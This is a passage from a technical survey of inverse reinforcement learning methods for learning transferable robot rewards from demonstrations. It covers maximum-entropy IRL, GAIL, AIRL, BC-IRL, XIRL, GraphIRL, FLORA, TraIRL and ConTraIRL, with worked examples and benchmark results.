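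## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Once the operator has recorded the demonstrations, an algorithm has to find a reward that explains them. As Gammelli and colleagues describe, most IRL algorithms first adjust the reward so that it scores the expert's behaviour above that of the current policy, then train the policy on the adjusted reward. They repeat these steps until the policy behaves like the expert.

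Imitation succeeds if the policy behaves like the expert, but reward transfer requires that a new policy can learn from the final reward alone in a different environment. Some methods that imitate very well produce a final reward that is useless for this purpose. Most of the tests below used mazes, simulated walking robots or arms that reach for a point in empty space, and only a few had an arm handle objects.

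### Maximum-entropy IRL

Suppose that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties such as whether the block ends on the mark. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every possible run a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. For deterministic dynamics, the formula is

P(run) = exp(w · f(run)) / Z(w),

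where f(run) lists the run's features, w lists their weights, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Of all the distributions over runs that have the same average features as the demonstrations, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond what the expert showed.

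The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w · f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is the expert's average features. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

f̄ − E_w[f],

or the expert's average features minus the learner's. If the expert's runs contain more of a feature than the learner's do, its weight goes up, and if they contain less, it goes down.

Two features in the block example are whether the block ends on the mark (1 or 0) and how many times it bumps the wall. Suppose only three runs are possible. The block ends on the mark without a bump in a clean run, ends on the mark after one bump in a clumsy run, and stops before the mark without a bump in a short run. The operator records eight clean runs, one clumsy run and one short run, so f̄ = (0.9, 0.1).

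With both weights at zero, the model assigns each run a probability of one third, so the expected features are (0.67, 0.33). The gradient is (0.9 − 0.67, 0.1 − 0.33) = (0.23, −0.23). After a step of size 1, the weights equal the gradient, and the probability of a clean run rises from 33% to e^0.23/(e^0.23 + 1 + 1), or 39%. Further updates bring the weights to 2.08 and −2.08. The model then predicts 80% clean, 10% clumsy and 10% short runs, as in the demonstrations, so the gradient is zero.

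The weights can be wrong for another table even when the gradient is zero. Suppose a third feature records whether the block passes the left end of the wall, which it does in clean and clumsy runs but not in short ones. In these runs, the feature always has the same value as "ends on the mark", so the two receive identical updates and finish with a weight of 1.04 each. If an obstacle on the target table blocks the way from the left end to the mark, a run that goes left and gets stuck earns 1.04, the same as a run that goes right and reaches the mark. To separate the two features, the operator would have to demonstrate on a table where the block has to go right. The selection rule of Villin and colleagues is designed to find such tables.

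When the dynamics are random, assigning probabilities to whole runs treats the expert as partly able to choose lucky outcomes. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL avoids this by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far, which leads to the soft-optimal expert described earlier. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

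### Early work on manipulation

Dynamic programming can compute Z exactly on a small map. A seven-joint arm has far too many possible runs for this, so the algorithm has to estimate the learner's term in the gradient from a sample of runs.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, simplified the problem by assuming only that each demonstration is *locally* optimal, meaning better than similar movements. Their algorithm, path integral IRL, also penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They used it to learn how an arm should choose among the many joint positions that put its hand in the same place, and to learn costs (rewards with the sign reversed) for planning grasps and other movements. A human operator can easily give locally optimal demonstrations, but comparing them with similar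 movements gives little information about very different ones, which the arm may need in a new layout.

In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel replaced the weighted features with a neural network. The gradient has the same form, but with the derivatives of the network's output in place of the features. They sampled runs from a policy they trained alongside the reward, and estimated Z as the average of exp(R(run))/q(run), where R(run) is the learned reward of a run and q(run) is the probability that the policy produces it. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some runs more often than others.

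The researchers tested the method on a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to put a plate into a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), people gave the demonstrations by moving the robot's arm by hand. A hand-written cost function for the dish task led to fast, rough movements that cracked a plate. For pouring, a simple affine cost function failed and only the neural network worked. The experiment shows that IRL can handle delicate objects, but the pouring test changed only the cup's position, so it is only weak evidence of transfer.

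### Why GAIL leaves no reusable reward

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two models against each other. A *discriminator* D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy receives a higher reward for actions with a higher D, so its behavior becomes more like the expert's, and the discriminator then has to detect subtler differences.

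If the training data contain equal amounts from each side, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / (p_E(s, a) + p_π(s, a)),

where p_E and p_π are how often the expert and the policy visit that state and take that action. For a push that the expert makes three times as often as the policy, D is 0.75, and the policy learns to make it more often. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every state and action. A fresh policy trained on this discriminator would earn the same reward whatever it did, which is why Fu and colleagues call it unsuitable as a reward.

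In practice, training may stop before D reaches 0.5 everywhere. But the remaining variation in D reflects how the last policy still differed from the expert, and a new policy on a new table will differ in other ways.

GAIL nevertheless imitates demonstrations well. With 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, it scored 1358.7 on the simulated ant, compared with 1238.6 for the method of Fu and colleagues and 1537.9 for the expert.

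### Adversarial IRL

That method is *adversarial IRL* (AIRL). It keeps GAIL's contest between a policy and a discriminator, but gives the discriminator a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned function, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action, which the algorithm fills in. As in GAIL, D ends at 0.5. But with this form, D can be 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π(a | s), and by then π is the expert's policy. So f becomes the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and it keeps this information even when D is 0.5 everywhere.

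The soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 takes the block round the left end of the wall 73% of the time, so f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for going left and log 0.27 = −1.31 for going right. The difference of 1 is how much more the left route is worth.

An unrestricted f is still a poor reward for transfer. It equals the expert's *advantage*, which measures how good each action is compared with the value of the state, and this depends on where the action leads in the source. A policy trained on it goes left because left was the better route on the old table. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

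f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward, and h is a shaping potential. A score that depended only on the current state would be the same for every action, so it could not match an expert who prefers some actions to others. The h terms make the score also depend on the state the action leads to, so g doesn't have to represent the expert's routes.

Training proceeds as follows:

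1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train g and h so that D is high for the expert's transitions and low for the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward by reinforcement learning.
5. Repeat until the policy matches the expert, then keep g for use in the target.

Substituting the formula for D into step 3 gives f − log π(a | s). The second term is an entropy bonus, so the policy maximises f in the same soft sense as the expert maximises the true reward. Fu and colleagues also show that if the policy is optimal for f, the gradient in step 2 is the maximum-entropy gradient. AIRL therefore performs maximum-entropy IRL using samples from the policy.

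If the source dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and the true reward r depends only on the state, then g converges to r plus a constant and h converges to the optimal value function V plus a constant. For example, suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the block is on the mark, γ = 0.9, and the start is two pushes away. Ignoring entropy, V is 1 at the mark, 0.9 one push away and 0.81 at the start. For a good first push, f = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while for a push that fails to move the block, f = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.08. The values 0.9 and 0.81, which depend on the layout of the table, are in h. The reward g is 1 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, apart from the constant, and remains correct when someone moves the wall.

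Fu and colleagues first checked this on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new dynamics. When they let g also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on this one did only slightly better than acting at random.

Later studies of AIRL still use its two larger transfer tests from 2017, the maze and the ant described earlier, though neither involves manipulation. In the maze, only the state-only AIRL reward consistently got a new policy to the goal. Policies trained on rewards that depended on actions went back to the blocked path. On the ant with two disabled legs, the state-only AIRL reward produced the score of 130.3, and GAIL produced the copied policy that failed to move forward.

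Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also tried an adversarial version of guided cost learning, which compares whole runs instead of single steps. It scored −44.8 on the disabled ant with a reward that included actions and −43.4 with a state-only one. They attribute these poor results to noise in comparing whole runs, which kept the method from learning a good reward even for the original task.

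### BC-IRL

Maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, raise the reward where the expert went and lower it where the policy went. According to *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), this tends to produce a reward that is high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. A robot that starts far from those paths then gets no indication of which way to go.

BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it produces. It is a *two-level optimisation*, with one problem nested inside another:

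1. In the inner level, the policy takes a step of reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. In the outer level, the algorithm measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. It works out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and through it this difference.
4. It changes the reward in the direction that makes the difference smaller.

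Suppose the operator pushed the block with 5 newtons of force at some point, and the updated policy pushes with 3. If a higher reward near the mark would have led to a harder push, the algorithm raises the reward there. The outer loss is the behaviour cloning loss, hence the name, but it changes only the reward. The policy still learns by trial and error and visits states the expert never did, so the reward has to be useful there too.

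For the inner level, Szot and colleagues used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from fresh runs of the current policy. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), which also reuses old runs, would not work here. It updates the policy using estimated values rather than the reward itself, so the algorithm cannot trace how a change in the reward affects the policy.

In the simplest test, a point had to move to the centre of a square, and the four demonstrations together formed an X. The table gives the point's average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run.

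| Method | Policy trained during reward learning | Fresh policy, same starting area | Fresh policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, exact Z | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The row for guided cost learning shows why a retraining test is necessary. The policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal perfectly, but a fresh policy trained on the final reward failed, even though nothing else had changed. Testing only the original policy would have made the reward look excellent.

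AIRL failed less severely. Its average distance of 0.53 is very uncertain, since it comes from three training runs with a standard error of 0.78. When Szot and colleagues trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the distance fell to 0.08. The AIRL reward peaked near the goal, but the policy needed a long time to find that peak. Regret, as defined earlier, assumes that the new policy is optimal for the learned reward, so it would hardly reflect this problem.

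The other tests are closer to manipulation. A simulated Fetch arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a given point in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20 cm cube, and the researchers then widened the cube. In the table, the first two methods train a new policy on the learned reward, and the other two use the copied policy without further training.

| Side of the goal cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Behaviour cloning | GAIL policy |
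|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

The original cube fills only about 5% of the largest one, so most of the goals in the last row were outside the demonstrated region. There the AIRL reward was no better than copying. The result was similar when Szot and colleagues left out the original region, at 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL. On TriFinger, a three-fingered robot, they gave a single demonstration and varied the starting position. BC-IRL's error was about half of AIRL's.

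These are good results for new goals and starting positions. But the dynamics stayed the same throughout, and the robots only reached for points without touching any object, so it is unclear whether BC-IRL would do as well as AIRL on the disabled ant, or whether either method would work with a heavier block.

### The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm

Other researchers have also reported poor transfer with AIRL. Some blamed the decomposability condition or its proof, which led to the rank condition in the previous section. Others replaced AIRL's original reinforcement learning algorithm with SAC, which needs less data, and found that transfer was still poor. Still others changed the policy's structure. *oIRL* (2020), for example, divides the policy into shorter sub-behaviours and learns a separate reward for each.

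Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL and attribute its poor transfer to the use of SAC in the source environment. With SAC, and several policy updates for each discriminator update, AIRL imitated experts faster and more closely on four simulated robots that swim, hop, walk and run. But the rewards it learned this way transferred badly, so better imitation in the source environment does not imply a better reward.

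One paper recommends using PPO to learn the reward in the source environment and SAC to train the new policy in the target environment. It tests this combination on three pairs of mazes and on the ant with either disabled or lengthened legs. In all five cases, performance was close to that of SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the simplest maze but was clearly worse elsewhere, and every version that used SAC in the source environment did poorly. The results also held for rewards saved at different points late in training, so they don't depend on a lucky stopping point.

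The explanations for this finding are weaker than the finding. One is a theorem that using SAC adds a term to the learned reward,

γα E[log π(a′ | s′)],

where α is SAC's temperature. This term depends on the policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy. If both maximise the same soft objective, as Fu and colleagues assume, the term cancels. In their companion paper, the one with the rank condition, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that learning from old runs makes the updates noisy, because the algorithm has to reweight actions chosen by an earlier policy. Standard SAC does not use such weights, so this argument does not apply directly. There may be a simpler reason. AIRL's reward for the policy already contains the entropy bonus −log π, and SAC adds another, so the policy has an incentive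 to act more randomly than the expert.

Whatever the cause, the result complicates the retraining test, because when a new policy fails, the fault may be in the learned reward or in the algorithm that trained the policy on it. Szot and colleagues used PPO in both source and target for all comparisons, so AIRL's 34% on the hardest reaching task might improve with SAC in the target. The choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since BC-IRL reached 76% with PPO too. A sensible check is to train another policy in the target on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget. If that policy also fails, the experiment is weak evidence about the learned reward.

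### Learning from related tasks

The methods described so far all learn from demonstrations of a single task. An operator who has taught a robot arm to open drawers and press buttons may want it to open a door after only a few more demonstrations.

*ConTraIRL* (2026) addresses a limited version of this problem, in which the target combines a goal and a set of dynamics that appear in the demonstrations separately but never together. A reward learned from all the demonstrations at once may depend on which goals were paired with which dynamics. The method therefore learns a representation of the dynamics that is shared across goals and a representation of the goal that is shared across dynamics. It requires labels for how far through the task each state is.

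Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, study a more open-ended version. Their method, MPG, receives between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task and 200 of each of several related tasks, and it can practise the new task in simulation. Its reward has two parts:

reward = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

The first part, d, comes from a discriminator that takes a demonstration as an extra input and estimates whether an action is what an expert would do *in the demonstrated task*. Because it trains on many tasks, it can learn which features of expert behaviour the tasks share. The second part uses an estimate, p, of how many steps the robot is from a state that the expert would visit. With Liu and Zhang's settings, moving one step closer earns about 0.1. This guides the robot when it is far from the demonstrations, where Szot and colleagues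 found AIRL's reward inadequate. Apart from the discount, this second part is potential shaping with −p as the potential, used deliberately to speed up learning.

MPG's success rate averaged 81.2% across nine simulated tasks. One task was a maze. The other eight involved stacking blocks or operating doors, drawers, levers and similar objects, and MPG averaged 79.6% on them. In seven of those eight, the positions of the object, the table and the arm varied, and the table also held distracting objects. Results ranged from 97.0% for opening a door to 57.6% for locking one, though the margin of error for locking was 31.8 points. The best alternative method, a form of behaviour cloning that also used the related tasks, averaged 40.7%. GAIL averaged 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL 26.1%.

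The MPG experiment has the most varied manipulation tasks in this section, but it does not test reward transfer. MPG learns its reward and policy together in the target task, and Liu and Zhang state that the finished reward cannot train a new policy from scratch. In their closest comparison to a retraining test, they trained a discriminator on the demonstrations alone, froze it, and used it as the reward for training policies. Those policies succeeded only 14.6% of the time, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting errors in the reward.

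MPG's advantage also depends on demonstrations being scarce. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, it averaged 85% over five tasks, compared with 70% for the simpler methods.

### Requirements and warning signs

| Method | Data | Compute | Symptoms of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL with features | Demonstrations and a list of features; the exact version also needs the dynamics | Low on small maps; the exact version is impractical for an arm | The learner matches the expert's features, but part of the reward is for something that only accompanied success |
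| Guided cost learning | Demonstrations and practice in the source | Trains a policy alongside the reward | The original policy succeeds, but a fresh one fails even in the source |
| GAIL | Demonstrations and practice in the source | Similar to guided cost learning | The discriminator gives about 0.5 everywhere, and a fresh policy learns nothing |
| AIRL | Demonstrations and practice in the source; a true reward that depends only on the state | Similar to GAIL, plus training a new policy in the target | The new policy repeats the old route, or wanders when it starts far from the demonstrations |
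| BC-IRL | Demonstrations that include actions, and practice in the source | Higher per update, because it differentiates through the policy's learning step | Success falls as goals move away from the demonstrated region |
| MPG | A few demonstrations of the target task, many of related tasks, and practice in the target | Millions of steps in the target, repeated for each new task | The trained policy works, but its reward cannot train another |

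## Choosing what the reward function can observe

A reward function can transfer only if its inputs mean the same thing in the target setting as in the source. AIRL addresses part of this requirement by making the reward depend only on the state, not the action. But an engineer can represent the state of a table in many ways, and the choice of representation largely determines which changes the reward can transfer across.

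### Four descriptions of the same table

Suppose four learners receive the same block-pushing demonstrations, in which the wall and the mark never move. Each learner fits a reward to a different description of the scene.

| Input to the reward | Longer arm | Repainted block | Moved wall | Moved mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Breaks: the images show an unfamiliar arm | Breaks | Breaks: no demonstration looked like this | Breaks: the old final image is no longer the goal |
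| Joint angles | Breaks: the same angles put the hand elsewhere | Works | Breaks: the arm needs a different path | Breaks |
| Position of the block on the table | Works | Works if the detector still finds the block | Works, unless the reward favours places on the old route | Breaks: the reward stays at the old coordinates |
| Relations, such as the distance from block to mark | Works | Works if the detector still finds the block | Works | Works, but a new job such as stacking breaks it |

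A reward function that observes only joint angles has no information about the block, so an arm that repeats the operator's motion but misses the block would get full reward, even on the original table.

A learner that receives the positions of the block and the mark can compute the distance between them, but it may still learn the wrong reward. If the mark never moved during the demonstrations, "the block is at x = 40 cm" and "the block is at the mark" fit them equally well. Giving the learner only the distance, which is a relation, rules out the first interpretation. It also assumes that absolute position never matters, which would be wrong if the operator also wanted to keep the block off a hot part of the table.

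### Aligning videos of different bodies

A human hand and a two-fingered gripper push a block differently, but videos of both pass through the same stages. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, trained an image encoder to recognise these stages without labels for the body or the stage. XIRL stands for cross-embodiment IRL, and its training loss, temporal cycle-consistency, works on pairs of videos:

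1. Take a frame from one video, say frame 30 of a hand pushing the block, and encode it as a vector.
2. Find its match in the other video. The match is an average of that video's frame vectors, with far more weight on the closest ones.
3. Look for the match's own counterpart in the first video in the same way, and calculate the expected frame number.
4. Penalise the squared difference from the starting frame. If the return trip ends at frame 33, the loss is (33 − 30)² = 9.

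The loss favours features that change in the same order in every video. The position of the block, for example, helps to return to frame 30 because it changes as the video proceeds. The colour of a sleeve doesn't help because it stays the same throughout.

The reward is the negative squared distance to the goal in the encoder's space:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ(s) is the encoding of the current image, g is the average encoding of the demonstrations' final frames, and κ is a scaling constant. A new policy then trains on this frozen reward.

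Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three objects into a zone. The agent was a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper, which took more than twice as long to do the task as the long stick. They learned the reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three bodies, then used it to train a policy for the fourth. XIRL's reward generalised to the new body better than three other learned rewards. In a second test, a simulated Sawyer arm learned to push an object with less practice when it used a reward learned from videos of people than when it was rewarded only for success.

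*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out that XIRL assumes every video shows a success. If some videos showed failures, their final frames would also contribute to g, so the reward would partly encourage the robot to reach failed states.

### From pixels to objects

XIRL's encoder still receives pixels, and its reward degrades when the target looks different from the videos. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) keeps XIRL's loss and the form of its reward but changes the input. Its method, GraphIRL, uses a detector to draw a box around each object. The encoder receives the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres instead of pixels, so the reward has no access to colour or texture. A network compares every object with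 every other.

In X-MAGICAL, Kumar and colleagues changed the body and the appearance together. GraphIRL succeeded 58% of the time with the gripper and 99% with the long stick, compared with 35% and 56% for XIRL. Kumar and colleagues also used a few hundred videos of people to learn rewards for training a simulated xArm. On a pushing task, policies trained on GraphIRL's reward succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 19% for XIRL and 51% for a hand-written reward. XIRL gave low rewards even to successful attempts because the simulated scene looked so different from the videos that its encoding was always far from the goal.

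On a real xArm, the pushing policies succeeded in 60% of 15 trials with GraphIRL, 27% with XIRL and 47% with the hand-written reward. The hand-written reward did slightly better than GraphIRL at reaching and at putting a peg in a box. These results are evidence of how well the policies transferred from simulation to the real robot, since the rewards were used only for training in simulation. During that training, GraphIRL also took its bounding boxes from the simulator's exact object positions, so the comparison with XIRL leaves out the detection errors that a real camera would add.

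Describing relations explicitly also helped. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with an ordinary network that received all the objects as one list, success at pushing fell from 80% to 61%.

### Programs that score tracked points

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went further in the same direction with FLORA, a method that learns from five demonstrations. For each kind of task, a person or a detector marks the gripper, the object and the target once in a reference image. A vision model finds the same regions at the start of every new run, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses these points in coordinates centred on an object, so the coordinates change little when the camera or the whole arrangement moves.

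The reward comes from a short program that turns the points into a progress score φ. For the block, such a program might score the distance from gripper to block until they touch, and the distance from block to mark after that. A language model writes candidate programs, and an optimiser tunes their thresholds and weights to maximise a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the share of time steps at which the program identifies the correct stage of the task, judged by labels from GPT-4.1;
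- the rank correlation between φ and time, which is 1 if progress always increases;
- the share of steps at which γφ(next state) − φ(state) is not negative.

The optimiser uses three of the demonstrations to tune the numbers in the programs. The other two help to choose among the programs, and the language model then revises the best ones using their scores.

The robot then receives a success signal plus potential-based shaping, with φ as the potential. Xu and colleagues add a second shaping term for milestones, which the robot keeps even if it later drops the object. The result of Ng and colleagues implies that neither term changes the optimal policy, provided that runs have no time limit or the final potential is zero. Otherwise, the last potential stays in the total. The learned part therefore guides the robot toward success. The success signal defines the task, so it also has to keep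 working in the target.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared FLORA with reward models trained on video and language, using eight manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ReWiND was the strongest of the other models. FLORA's ranking of good, partial and random attempts correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by the simulator's own reward, compared with 0.53 for ReWiND. Shifting the objects and gripper by 40 cm lowered these correlations to 0.57 and 0.40. Policies trained with FLORA succeeded 96% of the time on the four easier tasks and 42% on the four harder ones.

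The most direct evidence of reward transfer comes from a real Franka arm opening a box. Xu and colleagues froze each learned reward, changed the scene, and trained a policy for 30 minutes.

| Change to the scene | FLORA | ReWiND | Success signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shifted 5 cm in each direction | 20/20 | 10/20 | 0/20 |
| Box shifted 10 cm in each direction | 19/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 15/20 | 2/20 | 0/20 |
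| First new box | 18/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Second new box | 17/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

These are impressive results for five demonstrations, though the arm and the job stayed the same.

Object-centred inputs alone were not enough. Xu and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same tracked points with the same objective. Its score followed time almost perfectly (0.99), but it ranked attempts worse than the program did (0.60 against 0.80). Because all the demonstrations were successes, the network could do well on the objective by estimating how much time had passed, without learning what failure looks like.

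The program has a related weakness. If a peg jams and the robot has to pull back before trying again, φ falls and the shaping discourages the retreat. In theory, the shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but the robot may take longer to find it.

### Abstract states shared by several tasks

An algorithm can choose the inputs instead of the designer. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) presents TraIRL, a method that finds what several source tasks have in common. Its three parts train together.

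The first part is an encoder that compresses each state s into a shorter vector z, the *abstract state*. All source tasks share this encoder, but each has its own decoder, which tries to reconstruct s from z. Together they maximise

Σᵢ ( E[log qᵢ(s | z)] − λ KL(p(z | s) ‖ N(0, I)) ),

where i runs over the source tasks, p is the encoder and qᵢ is the decoder for task i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for departing from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much z can say about s. A larger λ therefore makes the encoder discard more.

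A discriminator D(z) then learns to give the expert's abstract states higher values than the learner's. Training D also trains the encoder, so z must keep whatever separates good behaviour from bad. A small network R(z) learns to give higher rewards where D is high. Gui and Doshi keep the reward separate from the discriminator because they expect a small network to pick up the broad pattern and ignore details of the source tasks.

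The TraIRL experiments used simulated walking robots with disabled legs. For the half-cheetah, one source environment had the rear leg disabled and the other had the front leg disabled, while the target had both working. For the ant, the sources and targets had different pairs of legs disabled. Experts supplied 50 demonstrations in each source and none in the target, where a new policy was trained on the frozen reward. The table gives the true return.

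| Target | TraIRL | I2L | RIME | AIRL-ME | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, both legs working | 5,835 | 4,513 | 4,061 | 3,726 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 2,191 | 2,098 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 2,188 | 2,190 | 3,591 |

I2L and RIME are imitation methods for changing dynamics, and AIRL-ME is a version of AIRL for several environments. I2L performed about as well as TraIRL in the source tasks, so TraIRL's advantage over it appeared only after the change. Part of TraIRL's advantage may come from its reinforcement learning algorithm, since it used SAC while I2L and RIME used PPO.

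Using two sources was important. A reward learned from only one, the half-cheetah with a disabled rear leg, led to a return of 533 when the front leg was disabled instead, compared with 5,499 for the expert. With two sources, the half-cheetah's abstract state was most sensitive to forward speed, which matters whichever leg is disabled.

The sources also have to cover what the target needs. Gui and Doshi disabled leg 0 of the ant in both sources and then made it the only working leg in the target. The return was 152, compared with 1,655 for the expert. Adjusting the encoder with one demonstration from the target raised the return to 1,397.

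Transferring a reward to a new goal was harder than transferring it to new dynamics. In Assistive Gym, a simulation of robots that help disabled people, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a feeding task and used it for an itch-scratching task. With the learned reward alone, the return was −20.1. Adding a bonus for reaching the itch raised it to −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2 and better than I2L's −10.1 with the same bonus. They don't report a policy trained on the bonus alone, so it is hard to say how much the transferred reward contributed.

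### Separating the dynamics from the goal

TraIRL compresses everything into one vector, which causes problems when both the dynamics and the goal vary. For example, the demonstrations may show a half-cheetah running forward on its front leg and walking forward on its back leg, while the new task is to walk forward using only its front leg. *ConTraIRL*, a follow-up from the same group, uses two encoders to learn separate representations of dynamics and goals.

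The dynamics encoder maps each state to a vector z and learns from pairs of expert states. If both states come from the same dynamics and task phase, the loss is 1 − zᵢ·zⱼ, which pulls their vectors together even when their goals differ. Otherwise the loss is max(0, zᵢ·zⱼ − ε), which pushes them apart until their similarity is at most ε. The goal encoder is trained the same way, except that it pulls together states that share a goal and a phase. A further loss makes expert states more similar to each other than to the learner's states. The reward of a state is the sum of two similarities, one to the average expert state with the same dynamics and phase, and one to the average expert state with the same goal and phase.

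The table gives results on unseen combinations. The first four columns show return as a fraction of the expert's, and the last shows the robot's success rate in Assistive Gym. The goals in Assistive Gym were feeding, drinking and scratching. "Dynamics" there meant the position of a pillar that the arm had to avoid, which is more like moving a wall than changing friction.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker | Swimmer | Assistive Gym |
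|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 62% |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 25% |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 31% |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 4% |

PCIL learns a reward by contrasting expert and learner behaviour, and SFM imitates the expert without an explicit reward. TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL when the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics changed, so TraIRL's poor results here come from having to recombine goals and dynamics. Merging ConTraIRL's two encoders into one cut its score on the ant from 0.93 to 0.27.

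However, every method in this test received some information from the target, by default a random 20% of the states in one expert run. On the half-cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 with 20% of the states to 0.53 with 10%, 0.27 with 5% and 0.04 with none. The policy for the target also trained alongside the encoders, so the test did not retrain a policy on a frozen reward. The method also needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and 20 phases of each task, and a person has to write the rules for the phases. The results are good evidence for separating the two kinds of information, but they are not good evidence that the separated reward transfers by itself.

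### Learning a prior over rewards

Meta-learning can also help a robot reach a new goal. It uses demonstrations of many tasks to learn what their rewards have in common, then infers the rest of the new task's reward from one or a few demonstrations of that task.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns initial weights for the reward network. For each training task, the algorithm adjusts these weights with a few gradient steps on some of the demonstrations, then measures how probable the remaining demonstrations are under the maximum-entropy model with the adjusted reward. It then updates the initial weights to increase that probability. After training on tasks with marks all over the table, the initial reward might already score the block's position sensibly, so a few demonstrations would only have to adjust it for the new mark's location.

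*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) instead gives the reward an extra input c, a description of the task that the algorithm infers from a single demonstration. The new task must be similar in structure to the training tasks. Such methods learn a reward and a policy that both depend on c, and they maximise the mutual information between c and the policy's behaviour to ensure that c affects how the policy acts (*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

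In this formulation, c describes the whole task, including its dynamics. A demonstration of a new mark on a slick table could therefore produce a c that mixes the mark's location with the table's slickness. ConTraIRL's separate encoders are meant to prevent this mixing, but they need labels for both.

### Discarding too little or too much

An abstraction that discards too little leaves spurious cues in the reward, such as the colour of the block or the posture of a particular arm. These cues were reliable in the source, so the policy does well there and the error appears only in the target. The reward may then be low even for successful attempts, as with XIRL on the xArm, or the policy may pursue the cue itself. More varied demonstrations help because they break the link between the cue and success. In a lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues restricted the five demonstrations to an eighth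 of the usual range of positions. FLORA's score for ranking attempts stayed at 0.89 within the task's normal range but fell from 0.92 to 0.17 after a shift in position. A person can also point out the relevant feature, for example by explaining a preference.

An abstraction that discards too much gives the same description to states with different true rewards. If the inputs include only the block and the mark, a table looks the same whether the glass on it is intact or broken, and no reward built on those inputs can penalise breaking the glass. The policy then gets a high learned reward while failing at part of the job. More demonstrations don't help, because the inputs still omit the glass. The designer has to add an input or a separate term, like the bonus for reaching the itch.

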